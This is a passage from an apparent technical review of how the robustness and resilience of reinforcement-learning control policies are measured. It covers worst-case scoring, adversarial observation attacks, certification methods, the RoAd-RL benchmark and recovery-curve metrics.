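As with policies A and B, which version wins depends on the range tested. The modified version is ahead up to ρ = 2 but behind at ρ = 3, where its bounding score drops sharply. Chen, Liu and colleagues count seven wins out of eight, one more than the table shows. The extra win comes from a bounding policy with a stronger penalty. That policy beat PPO at every distance, but only by 9.09 to 9.04 at ρ = 3.

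The researchers then loaded a real Go2 with 2 or 4 kilograms and made it trot at three speeds. The modified policy moved more smoothly in all six tests but followed the commanded speed more accurately in only three. Six tests are too few to establish whether ρ-robustness predicts performance on hardware.

The score has three weaknesses. It covers only the cells in a ring, not those inside it, so it can rise with distance. One of the pole-balancing policies scored 199 at ρ = 4 and 215 at ρ = 5, although a policy that has to handle everything up to distance 5 must also handle distance 4. Taking the minimum over the whole square would fix this. Distance also depends on how the tester draws the grid. On the Go2 grid, moving one cell reduced friction by 20% in one direction and increased it by 50% in the other. Larger rings also contain more cells, so an unlucky set of episodes is more likely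 to produce a low minimum.

The paper is also inconsistent, because it defines the score as a minimum but the captions of its results describe average rewards over the perturbed environments.

### Average or worst case?

The main objection to worst-case scoring is that the worst case may be implausible. Abate and colleagues give the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't depend on the drone's policy, so planning only for the worst possible wind may be too cautious. Sweeps can include even less realistic conditions. Chen, Hu and colleagues vary gravity from 60% to 140% of normal, a range no robot on Earth will experience. Such a test may still show how sensitive a policy is to errors in its load.

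The worst case can also fail to distinguish between policies. In an example by Abate and colleagues, an agent starts in a state that gives no reward and tries to reach one that gives a reward of 1 per step. One action succeeds with probability $\xi$ and another with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ is between 0 and 0.5. If $\xi$ is 0, neither action succeeds, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0. But the second action is better whenever $\xi$ is above 0. At $\xi = 0.5$ and a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing it gives a return of about 6.2, compared with 4.5 for always choosing the first. Abate and colleagues propose taking the policies with the best worst case and choosing one for which no other policy does at least as well under all conditions and better under some. This is a sensible way to break ties, but it doesn't settle comparisons like the one between A and B, where the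 worst cases differ.

Averaging a policy's return over possible conditions can hide how badly it does in the worst case. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two actions, one of which leads to a good state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$. If $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, always choosing the first action has the same average return as tossing a coin between the two. But in the worst case, when $p = 0$, the first action never reaches the good state, while the coin toss reaches it half the time whatever $p$ is.

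An average also depends on how likely each condition is. Policy A's mean of 680 is calculated as if all five levels were equally common. If levels 3 and 4 were each twice as common as the others, policy A would average 579 and policy B 614, so the ranking would reverse. A tester can give some conditions more weight without noticing, by testing more points at one end of the range.

Averaging can obscure rare failures. If conditions were nominal 999 times in 1,000 and at level 4 once, policy A would average 999 and policy B 700. Policy A is clearly the better choice if its return of 150 at level 4 means that a delivery arrives late. But if it means that the robot falls on someone, that failure is the most important fact about the policy, and the average barely reflects it.

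The choice of score should therefore depend mainly on how serious a failure would be and how much the designer knows about the conditions of use. If a worst-case score is the better choice, measurements can help set a realistic range for it. Chen, Hu and colleagues used hardware logs in their tests of the two-armed robot to find the real delay, 83 milliseconds, and the real error in its commands, 0.020 radians. Both were at the second of their four levels, so results at the fourth level are for conditions well beyond those they measured.

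### Conditions that drift

The sweeps above mostly hold the perturbation fixed throughout an episode or redraw it from a fixed distribution. In use, motors wear out and batteries run down. Grand-Clément includes three models of robust MDPs in which the transition probabilities change over time, but there seems to be no standard score for drift. Chen, Hu and colleagues include three tests of changing conditions on the hopper:

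- motor strength falls steadily from 100% to 80% over 1,000 steps
- motor strength cycles between 80% and 120% every 500 steps
- a force of 60 newtons pushes the torso for 12 steps out of every 250

The drift tests are scored with the same normalised return as the other tests, which can make drift look harmless. In the first drift test, motor strength averages about 90% over a full episode. A policy that can't walk at 80% might fall only near the end, after collecting most of its reward. Comparing the result with the separate test at a constant 80%, or reporting the return over the last 100 steps, would help to show this.

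The length of the test can change which policy scores higher, as policies A and B show. Suppose conditions worsen from level 0 to level 4 in five equal stages, and each policy earns its sweep return at each stage. After five stages, policy A has a total return of 3,400 and policy B has 3,180. If conditions then stay at level 4, policy B overtakes policy A after one more stage, with 3,680 against 3,550. After ten stages in total, policy B has 5,680 against 4,150.

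The time until performance drops below a required level is often more useful than the total, because an operator can use it to decide when to service the robot. With a required return of 600, policy A would last three stages and policy B four. Dynamic regret is another option. It adds up the gap between the policy's return and the best achievable return under the conditions at each stage, which separates bad decisions from losses that no policy could have avoided. However, calculating it requires knowing the best achievable return, and if two policies face the same drift, it ranks them in the same order as their total returns.

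These calculations assume that a policy performs equally well at a given level whether that level is constant or reached during drift. The assumption is reasonable when wear is slow and the policy reacts only to its current observation. A policy with memory might estimate the friction from its recent movements and act on an outdated estimate when the floor changes. Rapid cycles in the conditions can also make a robot sway in time with them. Only a test in which the conditions change as the robot moves would reveal either problem.

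## How is robustness to an adversary tested and certified?

An adversary chooses each perturbation to do as much damage as possible to a policy's performance. In an ordinary sweep, the perturbations don't depend on the policy. Sensor noise sometimes helps a robot by chance, and a heavier torso stays the same weight throughout the test. Some adversaries are real attackers with access to a sensor's data, but researchers mostly use simulated ones to search for a policy's worst case.

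### False observations, true states

Most of this research concerns false observations. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard formulation of the problem, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a true state $s$, but the adversary shows the policy a different state, $\nu(s)$. The policy chooses its action based on $\nu(s)$, and the environment's next state depends on that action and $s$. The paper's example is a car that steers by GPS. A false reading can make the policy steer into a wall, even though the reading doesn't change the car's true position.

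The adversary has to stay within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, usually in the maximum norm:

$$\nu(s) \in B_\epsilon(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s} - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

This means that no single observation variable may change by more than $\epsilon$. The worst-case return is the expected return under the most damaging adversary that obeys this rule at every step:

$$J_{\mathrm{wc}}(\pi) = \min_{\nu(s) \in B_\epsilon(s)} J(\pi \circ \nu),$$

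where $\pi \circ \nu$ is the policy acting on the adversary's observations. In a robust MDP, by contrast, the policy sees the truth and the environment itself changes. A walking robot may cope with every floor in the uncertainty set and still fall over because of a small error in its measured tilt.

### Two numbers with the truth between them

Nobody can calculate the worst-case return exactly for a large neural network, so researchers use attacks to bound it from above and certificates to bound it from below. Any attack is one particular adversary, so the worst-case return is at most the return under that attack. A certificate is a proof that no adversary within the budget can push the return below a certain number. If the certified lower bound is 400 and the strongest attack tried reduces the return to 650, the true worst case is between 400 and 650.

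The attacked return of 650 and the certified return of 400 can both change while the policy stays the same. A better attack might lower the first to 450, and a tighter proof might raise the second to 430. A policy can therefore look more robust than it is because the attack was weak, or less robust because the proof was loose. If a second policy has a certified return of 500 and an attacked return of 600, either policy could have the better worst case.

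The attacked return is also an average over a limited number of rollouts. Testers often try many attacks and report the lowest average, which is partly low by chance. Suppose 100 attacks all reduce the expected return to 650, and the tester runs each for 50 rollouts, whose returns have a standard deviation of 500. The lowest of the 100 averages would typically be about 470. Testing the chosen attack again on fresh rollouts removes this bias.

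### Attacks on the next action and attacks on the return

The simplest attacks treat each time step separately. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates how each observation variable affects a loss that measures the error in the policy's current action, then moves every variable by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes several smaller moves and recalculates after each. The maximal action difference attack (MAD), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, searches for the false observation that changes the action most.

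A large change in the current action does not always lead to a low return. In the earlier example, the machine drifts 10% further from its target at each step, and the policy pushes back by half the measured distance. An adversary that can alter the measurement by 0.5 can therefore change every push by 0.25 in either direction. If it alternates between the two directions, the changes mostly cancel out, and the machine settles into swings of about 0.16 either side of the target. If it always pushes the same way, it holds the machine 0.625 from the target. Both strategies change every action by the same amount, but the second causes four times the error because it plans beyond the current step.

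An adversary can plan ahead by estimating the long-term value of each action. The robust Sarsa (RS) attack, also from the 2020 paper, learns this estimate for the fixed policy and searches for the observation that triggers the lowest-value action. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead trains the adversary itself by reinforcement learning. For the adversary, the policy and the environment together form an ordinary MDP, in which its action is the false observation and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. It can treat the policy as a black box, without access to the network's weights. A perfect solution to this MDP would be the worst case, but a trained network only approximates it, which is why "optimal" is written in quotation marks there.

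In a newer attack, PA-AD, a trained "director" chooses the direction of the attack and an "actor" works out the false observation that produces it, as *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. This makes the search much smaller. The four-legged Ant robot, for example, has 111 observation variables but only eight joints to control, so learning which movement to provoke is easier than learning which readings to falsify.

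The table shows average returns under these attacks, as reported in three papers. The first two policies were trained with ordinary PPO, and the third with a method that discourages changes of action under small perturbations.

| Policy | No attack | Random noise | MAD | RS | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, PPO (2020) | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 | – | – |
| Ant, PPO (2021) | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | – |
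| Walker2d, trained for robustness (2025) | 4,875 | 4,907 | 4,833 | 2,775 | 3,356 | 997 |

On Ant, random noise barely affects the policy, while the learned adversary makes the robot walk backwards. The last row is from *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025). The policy in that row kept 99% of its return under MAD but 20% under PA-AD, so testing it only with MAD could make it look robust. The learned adversary also did less damage to this policy than RS did. An attack trained on the return is therefore not always stronger, since training an adversary can go wrong like any other training run.

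Attacks also need to be tuned for each algorithm. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the settings that produce the strongest adversary against one algorithm are often ineffective against another. Researchers who tune their attacks on an existing method and reuse them on their own method may therefore make it look more robust than it is. Andam et al. tested each policy against 2,328 learned attackers, where earlier papers typically used 30 to 200. Even this many attackers provide only an upper bound on the worst-case return, but they make a large overestimate less likely.

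### When changed actions matter

The action-change rate is the share of steps at which the policy chooses a different action under the false observation than it would under the true one. For continuous actions, such as torques, testers use the average size of the change instead. They should compare the two actions at the same true state, because comparing an attacked rollout with a separate clean one would also count differences caused by the robot being in a different state.

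There is a theoretical reason to measure this. The 2020 paper proved that a policy whose actions change little under attack can lose only a limited amount of return. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the constant in that result and replaced the largest change over all states with an average:

$$J(\pi) - J_{\mathrm{wc}}(\pi) \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{wc}})[s]\right]$$

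Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\pi_{\mathrm{wc}}$ is the policy under the worst adversary. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 if two action distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For a deterministic policy with discrete actions, the average of $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the action-change rate, with later steps counting for less.

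The bound is too loose to be a useful certificate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the discounted return is at most 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than that. The constant in the bound is 20,000, so the bound falls below 100 only if the attack changes fewer than one action in 200. The bound is more useful as a reason to discourage action changes during training.

The action-change rate can overstate or understate how much an attack harms a policy. MAD searches for the largest change of action, but the ordinary Walker2d policy kept 97% of its return under MAD and only 20% under RS. Many changes are harmless because the robot can correct them at the next step, but a single wrong torque at the wrong moment can make it fall.

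A rate of zero may just mean that the policy ignores its observations, as with the count of changed decisions on a power grid. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy environment of three states and two actions. The best policy has a return of 100 without an adversary and 0 with one, because the adversary can always trick it into the wrong action. A policy that tosses a coin in every state has a return of 50 in both cases. The coin-tossing policy has the better worst case here, but its behaviour stays the same because it uses no information.

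### Certificates from bounds on the network's output

One kind of certificate is calculated from the network itself. Given a range for each observation variable, the verifier calculates a range that is sure to contain every possible output. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes the ranges through the network one layer at a time. Suppose the observation $s$ lies between 0 and 0.2, and a network calculates $s+1$ and $s$ in separate units and then subtracts the second from the first. The output is always 1, but the method uses only the units' separate ranges, 1 to 1.2 and 0 to 0.2, so it gives an output range of 0.8 to 1.2. Other methods, such as CROWN, keep track of how the units vary together, which usually gives tighter ranges but takes more computation.

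When a policy scores each action in a list and picks the highest, its choice is certified if the lowest possible score of the chosen action is above the highest possible score of every other action. The 2020 paper reports the share of actions certified for policies that play Atari games, where the adversary can change each pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. For policies trained to make certification easier, the share was 100% on Pong and Freeway, 98.4% on BankHeist and 47.5% on RoadRunner.

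When 100% of actions are certified, the adversary cannot change any of them, so the policy's return is also certified for the rollouts tested. This does not follow at 98.4%, because one changed action may lead to a part of the game where nobody has checked the policy's choices. Uncertified actions are not necessarily weaknesses, however. The RoadRunner policy lost no return under a 50-step PGD attack, although the verifier could certify fewer than half of its actions. A second Pong policy, trained against PGD, had no certified actions and still won every point under attack.

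Certifying a return from bounds on the actions also requires knowing how the environment responds to those actions. This is easy for the drifting machine. The adversary can change each push by at most 0.25, so the next distance from the target is at most 0.6 times the current one plus 0.25. A machine that starts at its target can therefore never move further away than 0.625. An adversary that always changes the push in the same direction brings the machine arbitrarily close to that distance, so the certified limit is exactly the worst case. A looser bound of 0.35 on the change in each push would have given a certified limit of 0.875. Zhang and colleagues considered a certified return impossible for most realistic tasks because the dynamics and rewards are too complex.

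### Certificates from added noise

A year later, *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) avoided the problem by changing the policy so that it adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before acting. If an adversary shifts an observation by much less than $\sigma$, the noisy observation looks almost the same as it would have without the attack, so the policy's average behavior cannot change much. The argument doesn't depend on the internals of the policy or the environment, so the tester needs only rollouts.

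The tester first plays many rollouts with the noise but without an attack, and records how often the return reaches some level. If this happens with probability $p$, then under attack the probability is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $B$ is the adversary's budget. Suppose the return reaches 500 in 90% of rollouts and can never be negative. With a budget equal to $\sigma$, it still reaches 500 with a probability of at least 61%, so the expected return is at least 305. With a budget of $2\sigma$, the probability falls to 24% and the certified return to 118. Repeating the calculation for several levels of return gives a tighter bound.

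The difficult part of the proof is that the adversary can watch the episode and adapt. The paper shows that, for the purpose of the bound, such an adversary is no more powerful than one that uses its whole budget on the first observation.

These certificates depend on several conditions:

- The noise has to stay on when the policy is in use, and it may lower the normal return.
- The rollouts have to come from the same environment as the one the policy will face.
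- Because the tester estimates $p$ from a sample, the bound holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99%.
- The budget $B$ usually covers the whole episode. It limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes, over every variable and every step.

A total budget of 0.2 for a whole episode, spread evenly over 1,000 steps, allows a change of about 0.006 per step. The attacks in the table above could change every variable by a fixed amount at every step, which adds up to a far larger total. A certificate of 400 for an episode-wide budget and an attacked return of 650 for a per-step budget are therefore not lower and upper bounds on the same worst-case return, even if both papers write $\epsilon = 0.2$.

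Later work has mostly extended the kinds of guarantee. *CROP* (2021) bounds the mean or a chosen percentile of the return. It can also smooth each state separately and search through the possible changes of action, which gives a bound on the return without sampling whole noisy trajectories. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculates a lower bound on the mean return by solving an optimisation problem, instead of building the bound up from many levels of return.

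Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify lower bounds on a measure that penalises variable returns as well as low ones. They tested the method on a simulated lunar lander, a cart that balances a pole and a machine-maintenance problem. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds, but too much caution lowered the bounds again. The maintenance problem suggests that caution helps because a cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a misread level of wear is less likely to change its decision, but repairing too early wastes money.

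Their tasks are small, and their budgets are large compared with the noise. For the lunar lander, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, while the budgets went up to 1, which is 20 times as large. By the 2021 formula, a 99% chance of reaching a given return falls to a guaranteed 5% when the budget is only four times the noise. Certificates for the largest budgets can therefore be very weak.

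### RoAd-RL, a benchmark from 2026

Standard tests would make attacked returns easier to compare. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) provide a software library for this purpose and a set of results. They trained DQN, PPO and SAC on LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land on a pad, and on Highway, a driving task. They tested the six resulting policies under every combination of four attack conditions (three attacks and no attack) and eight defence conditions (seven defences and no defence), for 192 configurations. They ran each configuration for 120 episodes at each of five budgets from 0 to 0.05.

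Their score is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the area for the same policy with no attack and no defence. A score of 1 means no change. These are the scores without any defence (JSMA is an attack that alters only the most influential observation variables):

| Policy | Best average reward in training | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 273.4 | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
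| LunarLander, PPO | 122.5 | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 286.0 | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| Highway, DQN | 19.1 | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Highway, PPO | 28.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC | 163.5 | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

The clearest finding is that SAC is vulnerable on LunarLander. Its score of 0.590 under PGD is an average over all the attack budgets, including zero, so the damage at the largest budget is probably greater than the score suggests. If the return fell linearly as the budget grew, it would be at 18% of its normal level at the largest budget.

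PPO's scores above 1 on LunarLander do not show that it is robust. Mohan and colleagues explain that this policy performs close to a random baseline, and that small perturbations sometimes happen to improve it. Because the score is divided by the policy's normal return, a low normal return exaggerates the improvement. A gain of 4 points gives a score of 1.4 if the normal return is 10, but about 1.01 if it is 270.

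On Highway, PPO scores 1.000 under every attack, with or without a defence. Four of the same defences cut SAC's score there to below 0.55, and one of them to below 0.2, so defences can clearly distort what a policy sees. One explanation is that the PPO policy has learned to do nearly the same thing whatever it observes, like the policy that tosses a coin. It may also be robust. Since the score can't distinguish the two, it would help to test the policy on random observations, where a policy that uses its observations should perform worse.

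RoAd-RL's comparison between algorithms is also uneven because it limits attacks in the maximum norm for policies with discrete actions, such as DQN's, but in the Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of the change, for SAC's continuous actions. LunarLander has eight observation variables, so a maximum-norm budget of 0.05 allows all eight to change by 0.05 at once, which has a Euclidean length of $0.05\sqrt{8} \approx 0.141$. SAC's adversary was limited to a length of 0.05. With Highway's 25 variables, the maximum-norm budget allows a change five times as long as SAC's adversary could make. SAC did worse than DQN under PGD on LunarLander even though its test was easier, and its slightly better scores on Highway do not show that it is more robust.

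All three attacks also work one step at a time, and none is trained to minimise the return. DQN lost more under FGSM than under PGD, which is normally the stronger attack, so the PGD result was not close to the worst case. The attacks have access to the policy but not to the defence. Smoothing observations over time raised SAC's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, but an adversary that knew about the smoothing might undo much of that gain. On Highway, the same defence lowered SAC's score under PGD from 1.004 to 0.530.

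Mohan and colleagues list only one trained policy for each algorithm and task, and their three seeds vary the test episodes, not the training. The 600 episodes per configuration measure those six policies fairly precisely but don't show whether another SAC training run would be equally vulnerable. The 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies per setup, attacked all of them and reported the one with median robustness, which is a much better basis for comparing algorithms.

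## How is resilience measured?

Attacks and perturbation sweeps measure how much performance a policy loses during a disturbance. To find out whether performance recovers, a tester has to keep recording after the disturbance ends. The result is a recovery curve, which plots performance over time before, during and after it.

### The recovery curve

Recovery curves come from engineering. *Resilience properties and metrics* (2020), a review of that literature, describes the typical shape. Performance starts at its original level, and a disruption pushes it down to a lowest point. It recovers partly while the disruption lasts and fully some time after the disruption ends. Researchers read five main quantities from the curve:

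- the depth of loss, which is the original level minus the lowest level
- the time to the lowest point
- the time to recover
- the level regained
- the area lost, which is the area between the expected performance and the actual performance

If $P_0$ is the expected level, $P(t)$ the actual level, and the disturbance and recovery occur at times $t_d$ and $t_r$, the area lost is

$$A = \int_{t_d}^{t_r} \left(P_0 - P(t)\right) dt.$$

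Suppose two policies normally earn 100 points per step. A disturbance immediately cuts policy A to 20, and A recovers at a steady rate over 10 steps. The same disturbance cuts policy B only to 80, but B takes 40 steps to recover.

| Quantity | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of loss | 80 | 20 |
| Steps until full recovery | 10 | 40 |
| Steps until performance is back to 90 | 8.75 | 20 |
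| Level regained | 100 | 100 |
| Area lost | 400 | 400 |

The areas are equal because each loss forms a triangle, and half the depth times the duration is the same for both. If the points are parcels sorted in a warehouse, both policies fall short by the same number of parcels. But if the policies control a robot that falls over whenever its performance drops below 50, only policy B is usable.

Other ways of combining the quantities have the same problem. One metric in the review multiplies the share of performance left at the lowest point, the share regained and a factor for speed. If the speed factor is the longest acceptable recovery time divided by the actual one, and the longest acceptable time is 40 steps, both policies score 0.8. (The review prints this fraction the other way up, which would reward slow recovery.)

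The review also lists the area scaled to between 0 and 1, a score that depends on the period it covers. Both policies deliver 90% of their normal performance over the same 40 steps, but policy A delivers only 60% over its own recovery period. *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (2026), a paper on networks of computer-controlled machines, argues that the largest deviation, the recovery and the cumulative impact need separate analysis because no single number can show how they arise. The example supports this, and reporting depth, time and area together adds only one line to a table.

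Measuring how much performance a system regains also requires a reference level. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) scores a controller's adaptive capacity by the normalised difference between its error before an attack and its error after recovery. A score near 1 means that the later error is far below the earlier one. A controller that returned exactly to its earlier error would score 0, although most people would call that a full recovery.

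### Engineering and ecological resilience

All five quantities describe engineering resilience, which is how quickly and completely a system returns to normal. For small disturbances, a common measure is the characteristic return time, the time a deviation takes to shrink to about 37% (1/e) of its initial size.

Ecological resilience is the size of shock that a system can survive. The idea goes back to 1973, when the ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished a population's resilience from its stability. A population whose numbers swing widely may still be very good at avoiding extinction. According to *Resilience properties and metrics*, Holling gave no formula. He thought a measure would need the probability that an incident pushes a population out of its stable state and the distance to the next stable state, and he warned that measuring these would require an immense amount of knowledge.

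The drifting machine from the section on control shows that the two kinds of resilience can vary independently. Its characteristic return time is about 2 steps under the gentle policy $u = -0.5x$ and about 9.5 steps under the aggressive policy $u = -2x$, but its region of attraction is the same under both policies. A motor twice as strong would double the region and leave the return time for small errors unchanged.

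*Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) applies an ecological measure of resilience to walking robots. The researchers disturb each robot in six directions at ten strengths and record how often it survives. For each direction, they report the strength at which survival first drops to 50%. If 70% of rollouts survive a strength of 1 and 30% survive a strength of 1.5, this threshold is 1.25. If survival never drops that low, they report the largest strength tested as a lower bound. They chose survival because it means the same thing for learned and conventional controllers, regardless of the reward used in training. However, a robot that staggers until the end of the episode counts the same as one that regains its normal gait at once.

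Control theorists also use "resilience" in this sense. *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) calculates the largest disturbance under which a controller still completes a specified task, such as reaching two target areas in order. In one example, the limit was 0.036 with a linear controller and 0.078 with a quadratic one. The guarantee is probabilistic, and a few simulated trajectories missed the second target even though the disturbance stayed within the limit.

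Ecological resilience is similar to the largest perturbation tolerated in a robustness sweep, but the shock in a resilience test should end so that the system has a chance to return. *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL* (2021) drops this condition and calls a group of agents resilient if they keep a fixed fraction of their original performance after any change to the environment up to a given size. Most other papers would call this robustness.

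### Recovery on a simulated power grid

Tjhay and colleagues plotted recovery curves for their grid-management agent under three perturbation programs. One corrupts the agent's data at random, one deliberately changes values by up to 10%, and one has learned when and how to corrupt them. Each point on the curve is the return of a whole episode, and the area is

$$A \approx \frac{\Delta R_{h^p} + \Delta R_H}{2} + \sum_{i=h^p+1}^{H-1} \Delta R_i,$$

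where $\Delta R_i$ is the return of episode $i$ with corrupted data minus the return with clean data, $h^p$ is the first corrupted episode and $H$ is the last. If the differences over four episodes are −20, −60, −30 and −10, the area is −105. A loss is negative under this formula, but the paper's results seem to use the opposite sign, so a reader has to check which direction is better.

Two more metrics count episodes. Degradation time runs from the first corrupted episode to the one with the lowest return, and recovery time runs from there to the episode with the highest later return. Under the second definition, noise can determine the recovery time. Suppose a policy that no longer learns plays 35 corrupted episodes whose returns differ only by chance. On average, the lowest return will come 17 episodes after the first, and the highest later return another 9 after that. These values would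 suggest a decline and a recovery, although neither happened. With 350 episodes, the measured recovery would take about 88 episodes on average. A better rule would end the recovery when a moving average of the returns comes within a stated distance of the clean level and stays there.

An agent with fixed weights cannot recover from one episode to the next while the corruption continues, because the grid starts afresh each time. This curve is more informative for an agent that keeps learning in use.

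Counting drops in performance can mislead, because a single drop that ends in a blackout adds less to the count than several harmless dips. The trained attacker caused the fewest drops, 0.38 per 1,000 steps, even though it cut survival time to below 30% of normal.

### A large study of cooperating agents

Li and colleagues separate robustness from resilience by changing when the perturbation acts. If $G$ is the discounted return of an episode and $u$ is a perturbation, the two scores of a policy $\pi$ are

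$$J_{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[G \mid \text{normal start, } u \text{ acts throughout}\right],$$

$$J_{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[G \mid \text{start in a state that } u \text{ caused, } u \text{ has ended}\right].$$

Both averages run over the perturbations, the starting states and the randomness in each episode.

The study covers 18 simulated tasks: six with pairs of robot hands, six with quadrotor swarms, three with road traffic and three with voltage control. The researchers trained agents with three algorithms (MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO) and varied 15 hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) one at a time. They used 13 types of perturbation. Six affect observations and six affect actions, through random noise, a one-step attack or a learned attack on either one agent or all of them. The last type changes the environment.

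The study reports 82,620 experiments, which took about 230,000 GPU hours. It used 5 seeds, 18 tasks and 34 configurations, which implies 3,060 trained systems, each tested in 27 settings (one nominal, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience).

#### What the two scores measure

The resilience score is a return, so it doesn't show how long the recovery took. It also depends partly on robustness, because each test starts from the state that the policy itself reached under the perturbation. A policy that barely wobbled starts almost upright, so it has less to recover from than one that lost control. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, instead starts the policy in a failure state and records how often it still completes the task. Starting every policy from the same failure states would make comparisons of recovery fairer, although a good policy might never reach some of those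 states.

The scores for environmental changes are not directly comparable with those for the other 12 types. Both formulas are averages, but for environmental changes the study reports the worst of 50 sampled rollouts. Some of these changes also alter the scoring. For the quadrotors, they include changes to the collision reward and to the episode length, which varies from 10 to 20 seconds. Either can change the return even if the drones fly identically.

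Two quadrotor examples show why both robustness and resilience are worth measuring. In the first, the drones were resilient but not robust. Small errors in the observations pulled two drones slightly away from their goals, but both flew to their goals normally once the errors stopped. In the second, the drones were robust enough to cope with extra obstacles, apart from minor collisions, but they were not resilient. When they started from a disturbed state close to the goal, one accelerated too hard and overshot, and both struggled to settle. That state looks easier than the normal start, so the test may have measured the drones' unfamiliarity with it as much as their recovery from damage. (The paper's appendix has the headings for the two examples the wrong way round.)

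#### When a high nominal return is enough

Under mild perturbations, policies with higher nominal returns also tended to be more robust and more resilient. This link weakened as the perturbations did more damage. The paper reports that the weakening correlated with the damage, with $r = 0.85$ for robustness and $r = 0.76$ for resilience. Under large perturbations, robustness and resilience had little correlation with each other, so a tester cannot use one as a substitute for the other.

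The pattern was less clear for perturbed actions, mainly because MADDPG withstood them unusually well. Li and colleagues attribute this to the random noise that MADDPG adds to its actions throughout training. MAPPO and HAPPO did better with perturbed observations.

Robustness to one type of perturbation poorly predicted robustness to the others. Li and colleagues describe perturbations of observations, actions and environments as uncorrelated, but their test shows only that correlations are lower between these groups than within them. They draw the same conclusion about attacks on one agent and attacks on all agents, but the evidence for it is weaker. Their statistics imply that this comparison used 144 correlations. Twelve perturbation types form only 66 distinct pairs, so the analysis appears to have counted each pair twice and included each type's perfect correlation with itself. Without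 the duplicates, the difference would probably not be statistically significant. The difference for observations, actions and environments is larger and would probably remain significant after the same correction.

#### The effect of hyperparameters

In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing one hyperparameter mattered more than switching to a different algorithm. Li and colleagues express each change as a percentage of the gain that default training achieves over an untrained system. If an untrained system scores 10, the default 60 and a new setting 85, the improvement is 50%, because the new setting adds 25 points to the 50 gained by default training.

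Several changes helped on average:

- a higher learning rate for the critic, the network that estimates future returns, than for the policy
- Leaky ReLU, a variant of the most common activation function in neural networks
- more exploration, for MAPPO and HAPPO
- turning off GAE and PopArt, two standard techniques for steadying training

Saving the best version of a policy during training, instead of the last one, raised robustness by 13.6% on average, and nominal return and resilience by less than 3% each. The best version was the one with the highest sum of scores for nominal return, robustness and resilience, so some improvement was inevitable. Choosing it with one set of perturbations and testing it with another would give a fairer estimate of the improvement.

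Picking the best combination of settings for each task improved nominal return by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. These headline gains should also be treated with caution, because the researchers selected the combinations on the same three measures. When they used the chosen settings with ERNIE, a method designed for robustness, the gains were 89%, 66% and 83%. This is stronger evidence because the settings came from experiments with other methods, although the tasks were not new.

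The individual recommendations are best treated as starting points. Leaky ReLU and turning off GAE each helped on their own, but both had negative weights in the analysis of combined settings. On a simulated four-legged robot task outside the main study, turning off GAE also cut the return from 12,256 to 8,253.

### Recovery cost in household robots

A policy can recover quickly by doing a great deal of extra work. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* measures this work in ten systems that use a language model to direct a simulated household robot. These are not controllers trained by reinforcement learning, but a tester could apply similar measures to one. In simplified form, the recovery cost is

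$$C_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=t_d}^{t_r} \frac{\Delta\tau_t}{\tau^*_t}\, g_t,$$

where $W$ is the normal amount of work left when the disturbance occurs, $\Delta\tau_t$ is the time taken by step $t$ and $\tau^*_t$ is the normal time for such a step. The factor $g_t$ measures how far the system's planning, physical effort and accumulated problems exceed their normal levels. If a recovery takes five steps, each twice as long as normal with $g_t = 3$, and the remaining work is 10, the cost is 3.

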